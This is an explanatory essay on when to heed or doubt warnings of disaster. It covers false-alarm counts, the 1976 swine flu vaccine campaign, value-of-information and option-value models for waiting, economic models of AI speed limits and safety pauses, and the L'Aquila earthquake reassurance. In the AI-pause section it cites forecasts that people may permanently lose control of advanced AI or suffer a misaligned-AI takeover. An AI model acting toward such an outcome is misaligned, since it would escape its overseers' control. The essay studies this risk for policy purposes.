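If warnings of disaster were usually wrong, sceptics could reasonably begin with doubt whatever the subject. The largest attempt to check this is two collections of case histories. The editors of one, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), accepted that regulators can be too restrictive as well as too permissive. They explain in *Twelve late lessons* that they asked each contributor when the first credible warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. All the cases were missed warnings. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

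The European Environment Agency tried to fill this gap in 2013 with a second volume, which included Hansen and Tickner's review of the 88 alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Wildavsky wrote one of the main books they used. They then judged each case by the reviews of international bodies such as the World Health Organization, or by national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed. They classified the 88 cases as follows.

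| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, global warming, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Science unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites, ethylene dibromide (a pesticide) |
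| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

The list first appeared in a study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of counting false alarms but thought the researchers had classified many uncertain risks as real. He said, for example, that they had treated statistical links between a substance and a disease as known causes, and a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements. He argued that a risk that doesn't exist could be classed as real by those standards, which might explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but think the number of false alarms would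 remain small.

Even if every verdict is right, the count doesn't answer Sunstein's question of how often precaution does more harm than good. It shows how rarely the critics had found a government regulating a hazard that did not exist. The case of DDT and malaria, for instance, counts as a real risk because DDT is dangerous, but that doesn't settle whether critics such as Roger Bate are right that restricting DDT let malaria return. The count also leaves out harm from alarms that governments resisted. No government withdrew the MMR vaccine over the supposed link with autism, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

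### The swine flu campaign

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died after a forced march. They had a new strain of flu similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every new strain so far had led to a major epidemic, and two theories about flu cycles suggested that another was due.

In March a committee advising the government's Center for Disease Control met to consider vaccination. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, because he was wary of injecting foreign material into 200 million people. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. The centre's director, David Sencer, reportedly talked it over with a few members during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. He had some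 reason to worry, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

President Gerald Ford then consulted leading experts, who voted unanimously for a national campaign, though many felt he had already decided. The campaign went ahead even though two studies suggested the virus was milder than people feared. In one, British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms.

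About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign in December. By then, officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The federal government had spent over 100 million dollars on the campaign and later paid another 83 million in compensation.

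Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what scientists knew at the time. That seems fair, but Ford's advisers should have openly examined the proposal to store the vaccine. Storing it would have let manufacturers start at once while postponing vaccination, the step that could hurt people.

### Dangers that precautions may have prevented

Swine flu is an unusually clear false alarm because the virus also didn't spread in countries without a campaign like the American one. More often, when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the danger was never real or the precautions worked.

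By common estimates, companies and governments spent more than 300 billion dollars before 2000 correcting software that stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the "Y2K" alarm had been hype. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy, which had spent much less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the spending replied that these countries ran much of the same software, which others had already repaired. Programmers did find and fix real faults, but it remains hard to say how much of the spending was necessary.

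The evidence is better for the ozone layer, which critics also put on the list of 88. Scientists measured the damage before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and afterwards they could measure the decline in atmospheric chlorine from CFCs. In 2009 researchers led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without the restrictions, in which two-thirds of the ozone had gone by 2065. Nobody can observe that world, but other scientists can check the model's chemistry against the real atmosphere.

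Both of the agency's collections also began with cases that already had well-known reputations, so neither shows what share of future warnings will prove true. To estimate that share, researchers would have to record serious warnings as they appear and follow all of them, including those that are later forgotten. Even that record would help little in judging warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

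### Whether scientists exaggerate

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued that climate scientists tend to understate their predictions, contrary to sceptics' frequent suspicion that they exaggerate. They discussed studies that compared earlier projections, especially the IPCC's, with what happened later. Sea levels since 1990 had risen near the top of the projected range, and Arctic summer ice had shrunk faster than most models predicted. They also found overpredictions, but fewer. They suggested that scientists value restraint and objectivity so highly that they are slower to accept dramatic results than undramatic ones.

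However, Brysse and colleagues chose their examples rather than sampling from all predictions, so they can't establish how common the bias is. Later evidence is mixed. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and other climate scientists warned that some of the newest climate models projected more warming than other evidence supported. But a commenter on Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* noted that between 2014 and 2022 the IPCC had come to expect several kinds of serious harm at lower temperatures, in some cases about a degree lower. The commenter was somewhat sceptical of this change too.

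The direction of the bias may depend on who makes the prediction. A large committee that needs general agreement has reasons to leave out the most alarming possibilities, while the writer of a popular book has reasons to put them first. Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in a popular book. A reader who discounts every warning equally will probably discount some committees' warnings too much and some popular writers' warnings too little.

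### What a useful sceptic does

On this view, a good sceptic names the step in a warning that they doubt and says what would persuade them to accept it. The committee member in 1976 doubted the need to vaccinate people immediately, and a clearer sign of a pandemic would have persuaded him. Simon disputed that resources were running out and agreed in advance which prices would prove him wrong. Thorstad precisely identifies the steps he doubts but is vaguer about what would persuade him. He asks for "more and better direct arguments", and a person giving a warning could fairly ask what such an argument would have to contain.

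Someone who says only that experts have predicted doom before hasn't said which step in the argument for the warning they doubt, and no discovery about the present danger could answer them. Past failed predictions may justify a lower starting probability, but the lists of alleged scares don't show how much lower.

People who give warnings can meet the same standard. Ehrlich predicted that the famines would come in the 1970s, so by 1980 anyone could see that he was wrong.

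## When waiting for more evidence is worth its cost

In 1976, a committee member suggested storing the swine flu vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Whether this was wise depended on what doctors were likely to learn during the wait and how many more people might fall ill because of it, and had little to do with his motives. Weighing a false alarm against a missed warning doesn't settle such a case, because it leaves out the option of deciding later.

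### A rule for waiting

Suppose a government hears a warning and has a measure that would avert the danger. Five numbers describe its choice:

- *p*, the chance that the danger is real
- *L*, the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts
- *C*, the cost of the measure
- *r*, the chance that a study settles the question during the wait
- *h*, the share of the loss that becomes unavoidable during the wait

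Acting now costs *C*. If the government waits and the danger is real, it loses *hL* whatever it does later, which is an expected loss of *phL*. It also still pays for the measure, unless the study shows that there is no danger. The chance of that is *r*(1 − *p*). If the study settles nothing, the government takes the measure then. So

expected cost of waiting = *phL* + *C* − *r*(1 − *p*)*C*,

and waiting beats acting now only if

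*r*(1 − *p*)*C* > *phL*.

The left side is what the government can expect to save by avoiding a measure that the study might show is unnecessary. Economists call this the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone learns something before making it. The right side is the expected harm from waiting.

Let *p* be 0.1, *L* 1,000 and *C* 60. The measure is worth taking even without more evidence, since it costs 60 and prevents an expected loss of 100. Waiting is better only if 54*r* exceeds 100*h*. If a fifth of the loss becomes unavoidable during the wait, waiting is better only if the study has more than a 37 per cent chance of settling the matter. With a 30 per cent chance, the expected cost of waiting is 60 − 16.2 + 20 = 63.8, compared with 60 for acting now, so the government should act.

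If no study can settle the question in time, *r* is zero and waiting is never worthwhile, because the government would suffer the harm of the delay and then face the same choice knowing no more than before. An informative study doesn't help either if the government would do the same thing whatever the study found.

An interim measure can make waiting the better choice. Suppose the government can cut *h* from 0.2 to 0.05 at a cost of 5. Waiting then costs 60 − 16.2 + 5 + 5 = 53.8, which is less than acting now. One such proposal was to store the vaccine so that doctors could start injecting people sooner if a pandemic began. David Sencer objected that distribution would still take too long, in effect disputing the value of *h*.

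The government can apply the rule again after an inconclusive study, but it should usually expect less from the next one. Suppose each wait makes a tenth of the original loss unavoidable. A study with a 30 per cent chance of success is worth waiting for because its value, 16.2, exceeds the 10 lost by waiting. If it is inconclusive, a follow-up with a 10 per cent chance is worth only 5.4, which is too little to justify another wait. A request for more research can therefore be reasonable at first and unreasonable later, even if the same person repeats it word for word.

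### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes the measure works completely and costs the same later as now, the study is free, and its answer is right. It also assumes the government cares only about expected costs and learns equally fast whether or not it has acted. Finally, it assumes the measure is still worth taking if the study is inconclusive, which is false if the danger is improbable enough.

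One further assumption is that the government can't recover any of the money once it has acted. Suppose instead that it can repeal the measure and get back half of the 60 if the study finds no danger. Acting now then has an expected cost of 60 − 0.3 × 0.9 × 30 = 51.9. That beats even waiting with the interim measure. If *s* is the share of the cost that the government can recover, waiting is better only if

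*r*(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*C* > *phL*.

The harm a restriction does is a reason to wait only to the extent that it can't be undone. A ban that a minister can lift next year with little damage needs less evidence than one that would permanently close an industry.

### Option value and irreversibility

Economists first worked out this kind of reasoning for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, considered projects that nobody could undo. A company can't restore a valley after damming it, but it can still build the dam later if it waits. Comparing building now with never building leaves out the benefit of keeping that choice open. This benefit, called option value, exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

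The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a hypothetical example in which preserving a forest yields 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting and then clearing it for farming yields 140 in either case. An owner who waits to find out can therefore get 320 if the forest is very valuable and 140 if it isn't, whereas one who commits now to preserving it forever may end up with 60. The OECD adds that waiting gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty.

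Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an exact rule for such projects. He calls the gain from learning before the decision the quasi-option value. The simple option value is what it is worth to be able to carry out the project later even if nobody learns anything. Someone should go ahead now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

In one of his examples, a project costs 1 and will return either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Its expected profit is 1 if it starts now. An investor who waits will learn the return first and invest only if it is 4, so the expected profit is half of 3, or 1.5. If a profit after the wait is worth a fraction *β* of the same profit today, waiting is better when *β* is above two-thirds, because 1.5*β* then exceeds 1. (Of the 1.5*β*, *β* is the simple option value and 0.5*β* the quasi-option value.) A project with a positive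 expected profit can therefore be worth postponing, as long as the delay doesn't reduce the value of that profit too much.

There are few estimates of how large these values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than how researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people would pay less if they had to give up the chance to learn for another year, and the reduction was more than 75 per cent of their average offer.

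For the valley, irreversibility is only a reason to wait, since a dam would both destroy the valley and use up money that nobody could recover. In climate policy, these two kinds of irreversibility favor opposite choices, as Ha-Duong (1998) points out in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for so long that postponing cuts may commit people to lasting damage, but cutting emissions early means spending money on power stations and other equipment that may prove unnecessary. Regulation can also be hard to reverse if firms have closed or skilled people have left the field. Someone who says "we can't undo this" has therefore given a reason for caution, but hasn't yet shown whether acting or waiting is more cautious.

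### Ha-Duong's estimate for climate policy

Ha-Duong tried to measure which irreversibility mattered more. In his model, governments choose between cutting emissions hard for two decades and staying close to business as usual. In 2020, then 22 years away, they learn how bad the damage will be and choose to limit carbon dioxide to either 450 or 550 parts per million. There is a 10 per cent chance that the damage is 7.8 times the low estimate.

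Research can improve the decision about whether to adopt a strict limit only when the limit's cost lies between the low and high estimates of the damage it would prevent. If the cost is below the low estimate, governments should adopt the limit whatever scientists discover, and if it is above the high estimate, they should reject it.

In Ha-Duong's central case, early cuts cost 0.51 per cent of a year's world product more than business as usual if he ignored the prospect of learning. Allowing for learning reduced the difference to 0.26 per cent. The other 0.25 per cent, then about 50 billion dollars, was the option value of early cuts. He then changed one assumption at a time, and some of the results appear below. A negative number means early cuts were cheaper.

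| Case | Extra cost of early cuts, ignoring learning (% of world product) | Extra cost, allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Energy system adjusts faster (20 years, not 50) | −0.56 | −0.26 |
| Energy system adjusts slower (200 years) | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| Discount rate of 3 per cent, not 4 | −13.3 | −3.99 |
| 50 per cent chance of high damage, not 10 | −10.9 | −6.05 |

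The option value of early cuts was positive in six of Ha-Duong's ten cases and negative in four. In every case, the prospect of learning narrowed the cost gap between the two policies, because governments could partly correct a mistake later. It never changed which policy was cheaper. He attributes this to giving governments only two near-term policies to choose from, so they couldn't respond by cutting slightly more or less.

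The discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one, did change the answer. Lowering it by one percentage point made early cuts far cheaper than business as usual. People who seem to disagree about whether to wait for evidence may instead disagree about how much to care about their grandchildren, which climate research can't settle.

### Why expecting to learn can favour waiting

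Governments that expect to learn more about global warming should not necessarily cut emissions more now. Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed this in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, after many economists had concluded the contrary from Arrow, Fisher and Henry's work. In 1980 Larry Epstein had worked out one condition that guarantees that the prospect of learning favours the more flexible choice, and another that guarantees the opposite. Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither, so Epstein's theory can't be used to predict which way the effect goes. They also adapted an existing model that used real data. For most of the values they tried, the best level of current cuts was lower if governments expected better information.

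A government that expects to learn more doesn't have to insure itself now against the worst case, as it would if it could never learn more. It can make deep emissions cuts later if the news is bad and save the money if it is good. Today's emissions take away a choice only if the government later wants a lower concentration of greenhouse gases than it can still reach. Bretteville and Aaheim (2003), in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy*, find that irreversible warming adds an option value to early action only if there is some chance that this will happen.

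Times Higher Education reported the brothers' work as showing that cutting emissions would be economically damaging, and quoted Alistair Ulph's warning that higher fuel prices could be "politically very dangerous". But their result only compares the best level of cuts with and without the prospect of learning more, and the lower level may still be high.

Other economists questioned the case for waiting. According to Bretteville and Aaheim, Charles Kolstad had also played down irreversible warming and stressed the money sunk in equipment, but the equipment in his model never wore out. Two other researchers let it wear out slowly and reached the opposite conclusion. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found no simple answer when uncertainty about the build-up of a pollutant is small, but concluded that society should cut emissions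 immediately when the uncertainty is large enough. Anthony Fisher thought the models tended to favour waiting because their builders had assumed that delay costs little. In the simple rule, that assumption is a low *h*, which nearly always makes waiting look good.

Modellers can also expect too much from research. Their models usually include a date by which scientists will know the answer, but the IPCC's range for future warming widened between its 1995 and 2001 reports. Bretteville and Aaheim attribute the widening to better understanding of the links between emissions and temperature. The research was worth doing, but a government that had waited for the range to narrow before deciding would still have been waiting in 2001.

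### Learning by acting

The simple rule also treats the study as separate from the measure, although people sometimes learn about a danger by acting on it. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* contains a model in which even a climate sceptic has reason to cut emissions rather than wait until scientists know what drives warming, because watching how the climate responds would help to show whether people are the cause. Raising emissions would be informative too, but nobody could take the extra gas back.

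The same reasoning can support taking a risk. Ha-Duong quotes an argument by Fisher and Michael Hanemann that the case for some development becomes stronger if people can learn its consequences only by undertaking it. An AI company could make this argument for building its next model, since regulators might study today's systems for years without discovering how a much more capable one behaves.

In AI debates, a company that wants to wait for more evidence usually means putting off regulation, while a critic usually means putting off the next AI model, a delay that is itself a protective measure. Two economic models published in 2026 concern waiting in the critic's sense.

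In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) suppose that a technology is either good or harmful and that nobody yet knows which. A firm decides how far to scale it up and can't scale it back down. People learn both by using the technology more and by waiting, for example because some side effects take years to appear. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it takes more risks than society would want, because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain.

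Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives the regulator a better worst-case outcome than an adaptive speed limit. Under this policy, the regulator caps the scale of the technology at each date at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as it learns more. The guarantee holds however the firm learns and whichever of these risk-taking preferences the firm has.

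The proof depends on the fact that a firm staying below the cap must think going slower is worth the lost profit, perhaps because bad news may be coming. Society is more cautious than the firm, so it gains from this restraint too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this policy is the only one with the same guarantee that gives the regulator no reason to change its mind later.

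The regulator has the most reason to set a low cap when a danger is likely to emerge with time alone and scaling up would be hard to survive if the danger were real. It has less reason when people learn mainly through use, or when each year of delay gives up large benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, but they consider a version in which researchers may make the technology safe during the wait, which gives the regulator another reason to go slowly.

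In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments seemed premature with hindsight, because continued scaling had taught people so much and had not caused significant harm. The experience since then is good evidence about how much people learn by doing, but weaker evidence that scaling was worth the risk, since a bad gamble can turn out well. The model evaluates a policy by what people know when they choose it.

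### Pausing AI to make it safer

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes the danger of AI as given, so the reason to pause is to make AI safer, not to find out whether it is dangerous. Gan considers a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable models and safety research. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling. It also wants to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than twelve months late, because a rival might overtake the company. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is.

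Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it. The last model would exceed the ceiling about 57 times over, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Gan infers from the group's judgements that one halving would take 2.9 months if all the company's computing power went into safety. The work therefore needs at least

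5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months,

out of the 18 + 12 = 30 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan infers, no policy can keep both promises.

One policy that can work is for the company to spend a year using all its computing power for safety research, then develop its models on the original schedule, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can use the rest to make the models safer. Gan calculates that this policy keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as inferred. At that level, the policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services and get nothing until month 30. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

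A pause can do more good if it starts later. Gan compares starting dates for a twelve-month pause in which the company moves its development effort into safety and keeps serving customers. If early safety research stays useful for later models, starting at once is best and leaves a 15 per cent risk. But if, as the models improve, research becomes three times as productive and half of the early findings go out of date, the best time to start is just after month 9. Waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, to 27 per cent from 30 per cent for starting at once. By month 17, starting a pause would make things worse, because the company would run a dangerous model for another year with little development left to protect.

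Slowing down can even add to the danger if safety research achieves nothing. In one of Gan's examples, limiting the share of computing power used for development raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. If the danger continued or grew after that, reaching that point sooner would help much less.

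Gan describes the figures as judgements, not estimates, and the model assumes that the company obeys the rules and that assessors can measure the monthly risk. The relation between evidence and lost services is more robust than the figures. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the inferred value, the smallest loss to customers under this kind of policy would be 4.1 per cent of five years' services instead of 13 per cent. At the inferred productivity, however, the policy with the smaller loss leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the other leaves 2 per cent. Measuring how much safety research reduces danger would therefore be valuable even to people who have already decided to slow down.

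### Why careful people can still disagree

The simple rule shows which numbers matter, but not their values. The table below uses the original example, with a 30 per cent chance that the study succeeds. The four people in it agree on everything except one number.

| Belief | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 63.8 | Act |
| Danger half as likely (*p* = 0.05) | 60 | 38.9 | Wait |
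| Half as much harm during the wait (*h* = 0.1) | 60 | 53.8 | Wait |
| Loss a fifth smaller (*L* = 800) | 60 | 59.8 | Almost equal |

The person who thinks the danger half as likely would also decide differently after an inconclusive study. They would not adopt the measure, because it costs more than the loss they would then expect it to prevent. None of the four has made a mistake in reasoning.

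Disagreements about AI are much wider than this. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent, Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures cover different events and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but people who start from them could easily reach opposite conclusions about waiting. Laws that require companies to test their systems or report incidents could narrow these disagreements by making it more likely that people learn something while they wait.

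The value of *h* is especially important for the largest catastrophes. If the loss in the example were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, even a study certain to settle the question would be worth waiting for only if the delay made less than 0.054 per cent of the loss unavoidable. Someone who thinks a government could stop a dangerous AI system just as easily next year may put *h* at zero, and then any useful study is worth waiting for. Someone who thinks companies may release a system that nobody can recall will put it much higher. They can test these estimates without a record of past extinctions, by looking at how long it takes to pass and enforce a law and whether anyone has managed to withdraw a model once people have copied it.

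## Whether calls for calm prevent panic or postpone protection

People who want to wait for more evidence often ask everyone else to stay calm. They may be asking others to reason carefully, without letting fear determine their conclusions, or to avoid alarming the public. A person can do one without the other. A doctor can study a scan calmly and then tell the patient to have surgery tomorrow, and an official can soothe a whole town without having studied anything. People in the dispute over AI ask for calm in both senses.

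Hardly anyone objects to careful reasoning, but keeping people calm needs a separate justification, because people who don't know about a danger can't protect themselves from it.

### The case for not alarming people

Fear can set off a rush that does more harm than the original danger. A sound bank can fail if enough depositors withdraw their money because of a rumour, and shoppers who expect a shortage can cause one. A depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to go first, so even sensible people can join a bank run.

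People also have limited attention for alarms. A family may spend one night in the car after a tremor, but probably not every night for six months. Besides any direct harm, such as the injuries from the 1976 swine flu vaccine, a false warning may make people less likely to believe the next one.

These are reasonable worries, but they rest on claims about how people behave, which researchers can check.

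### How often people panic

In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) reviewed decades of research on disasters. Some writers use "panic" to mean extreme and groundless fear, while others use it to mean flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, such as parents leaving small children behind. Flight of that kind is very rare.

The most famous example is the 1938 American radio play about a Martian invasion. Only about 12 per cent of the audience thought it might be real news, and the stories of people fleeing came from newspapers, not from the researchers' survey. Later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious report of a nuclear accident, and other media soon described widespread panic. Researchers surveyed the population and found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the report, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled. Norris Johnson studied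 a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a crush at a rock concert that killed 11, and found that even there most people cooperated and helped one another.

*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that people usually panic only when four conditions coincide: they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the exits seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. None of these conditions is present when an official is deciding whether to warn a city about something that may happen next week. The same work reports that the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center found panic to be of very little practical importance in the more than 500 events it studied. Mawson (2005) likewise finds that mass panic is uncommon in combat, air raids and fires, and that people commonly help one another.

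This result depends partly on how panic is defined. Quarantelli leaves out financial panics, and stockpiling food doesn't count either, because the shopper hasn't abandoned anyone. The research is therefore useful for answering an official who expects a stampede, but much less useful for answering a central banker who fears a financial panic.

Clarke, also a sociologist, thinks officials still expect stampedes partly because of disaster films, but adds that officials spread the same picture themselves. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that people in power can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, drawing on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They call their argument evocative rather than definitive, and they don't count how often any of this happens. Their argument is still a reason to check whether an official who wants to prevent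 panic has evidence that people are close to it.

### What frightening messages do

People can also respond badly to fear without panicking. They may stop listening, or decide that the danger is exaggerated. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the experiments on this question, which came from 127 articles and covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message, about smoking or HIV for example, with people who received a less frightening one or none. The outcomes were attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the average effect was

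*d* = (average with the frightening message − average without it) / standard deviation = 0.29.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message did better than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect is modest but in the direction the senders wanted.

Messages worked better when they told people that they could do something about the danger and that it would help. Frightening messages without such a statement still worked, although some theories predict that they will backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals made things worse on average. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, so there may be little to gain from exaggerating. Messages that asked for a single act, such as a vaccination, worked better than those that asked for a lasting change of habits.

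The evidence on fear appeals has gaps that matter for catastrophes. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how frightened people were, so it isn't clear that fear caused the effects. All the studies were experiments, and a real campaign may have different results. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found better attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found no difference in how many people had a tetanus jab. Researchers also still disagree about the technique. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that it triggers defensive reactions and works only in very rare cases.

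Most of these messages concerned well-established dangers. Experiments on flossing or seat belts can't show how repeated false alarms about disasters affect people's trust, so the worry about credibility remains unresolved. There is much less support for the idea that frightening people generally backfires.

### The reassurance at L'Aquila

L'Aquila is a medieval city in one of the most dangerous earthquake zones in Italy. Earthquakes largely destroyed it in 1461 and 1703. Small tremors began in October 2008 and became more frequent. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) gives the prosecutor's count as 69 in January, 78 in February and 100 in March.

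Meanwhile, Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting earthquakes with home-made detectors of radon, a gas he believed escapes from the ground before they strike. Scientists have never shown that the method works. In late March he warned of a strong earthquake, probably near Sulmona, about 50 kilometres from L'Aquila, and the warning leaked out. A mistaken warning like this can do harm, since anyone who had left Sulmona for L'Aquila would have moved towards the danger.

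On 30 March a tremor of magnitude 4.1 shook L'Aquila. Officials cited Giuliani for causing alarm and barred him from making public statements. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, called the government's commission on major risks to a meeting in L'Aquila the next day. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that, in a telephone call to a local official, he described the meeting as a "media operation" to reassure the public and silence Giuliani.

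Six scientists and engineers met there for an hour on 31 March, with Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, and about a dozen local officials and other outsiders. Asked whether the tremors could lead to a disaster like that of 1703, the seismologist Enzo Boschi replied that this was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. Boschi later wrote that they had not discussed, even minimally, what people should do.

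In television interviews before and after the meeting, however, De Bernardinis told the public that the situation was normal and that there was "no danger". He added that scientists regarded the tremors as favourable because they discharged energy. When a journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local red. Most seismologists reject the idea that small tremors make a large one less likely, and two of the experts later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with it. But the commission issued no statement of its own, and nobody drew up the minutes until after the earthquake.

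Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April there was another strong tremor. The surgeon Vincenzo Vittorini had grown up in a family that went outside whenever the ground shook, and his father would stand in the piazza until morning. This time Vittorini remembered the official reassurances and persuaded his wife and nine-year-old daughter to stay indoors. At 3.32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their building and killed his wife and daughter. In all, 309 people died in L'Aquila and nearby towns.

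### What the courts decided

The prosecutor charged the six experts and De Bernardinis with manslaughter. According to Eos, the case concerned 29 of the deaths. More than 5,000 scientists signed an open letter supporting the defendants, protesting that nobody can predict the time, place and strength of an earthquake. That is true, and the prosecutor agreed. He accused the defendants of failing to assess the risk properly and of giving people incomplete and contradictory information. He pointed out, for example, that one of the experts, Franco Barberi, had led a 1999 survey that found more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse.

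In October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, sentenced all seven to six years in prison. He held that their "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis had persuaded people that they would be safe indoors. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that he considered them more guilty because they had taken part uncritically in Bertolaso's media operation.

Appeal judges acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Cartlidge (2015) explains in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* that the judges accepted that official reassurance had led some victims to stay indoors, but blamed De Bernardinis alone for it. They reasoned that the law on the commission's duties was too vague to convict anybody, so the court should judge the experts by the science of the time. In their view, that science gave no reason to think the tremors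 had raised the risk. Italy's supreme court confirmed the outcome in November 2015. A prosecutor there argued that the experts had been neutral, and therefore not reassuring, when they said the chance of a major earthquake had neither risen nor fallen.

Some seismologists dispute the science in that judgment. Francesco Mulargia of the University of Bologna said it is false that a cluster of tremors leaves the probability of a large earthquake unchanged, although 99 clusters in 100 are not followed by one. According to the American seismologist Thomas Jordan, a medium-sized shock during a run of tremors can multiply the short-term risk by 100 to nearly 1,000, though the risk remains low. Even if the risk had been no higher than usual, that was little reason for reassurance in a city that earthquakes have largely destroyed twice.

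What the experts intended is a separate question from what De Bernardinis said. Boschi said in 2011 that the meeting was meant to calm the population, and that the scientists only understood this later. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that judges in a civil case found no confirmation that the experts, apart from De Bernardinis, had set out to reassure anyone. The same judges refused compensation over the deaths of students, whom they considered incautious. That is hard to accept when an official had told the whole city there was no danger.

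### What a better message could have said

The engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues had studied runs of tremors in three other parts of Italy and found that a major earthquake followed a medium-sized shock within several days about 2 per cent of the time. An alarm after such a shock would therefore have been false about 98 times out of 100, and in most of those cases people would have forgotten De Bernardinis's remark about a glass of wine.

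At 2 per cent, a precaution is worthwhile if a missed warning is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose officials had emptied the whole area after every such shock, and that each major earthquake would otherwise have killed 309 people. They would have saved on average

0.02 × 309 ≈ 6 lives

per evacuation. A repeat of 1703 would kill far more, but officials could reasonably have decided against moving tens of thousands of people for that. Advising families in fragile old buildings to go outside after a strong tremor would have cost very little, and many of them had always done so. The reassurance took away a precaution that people already had.

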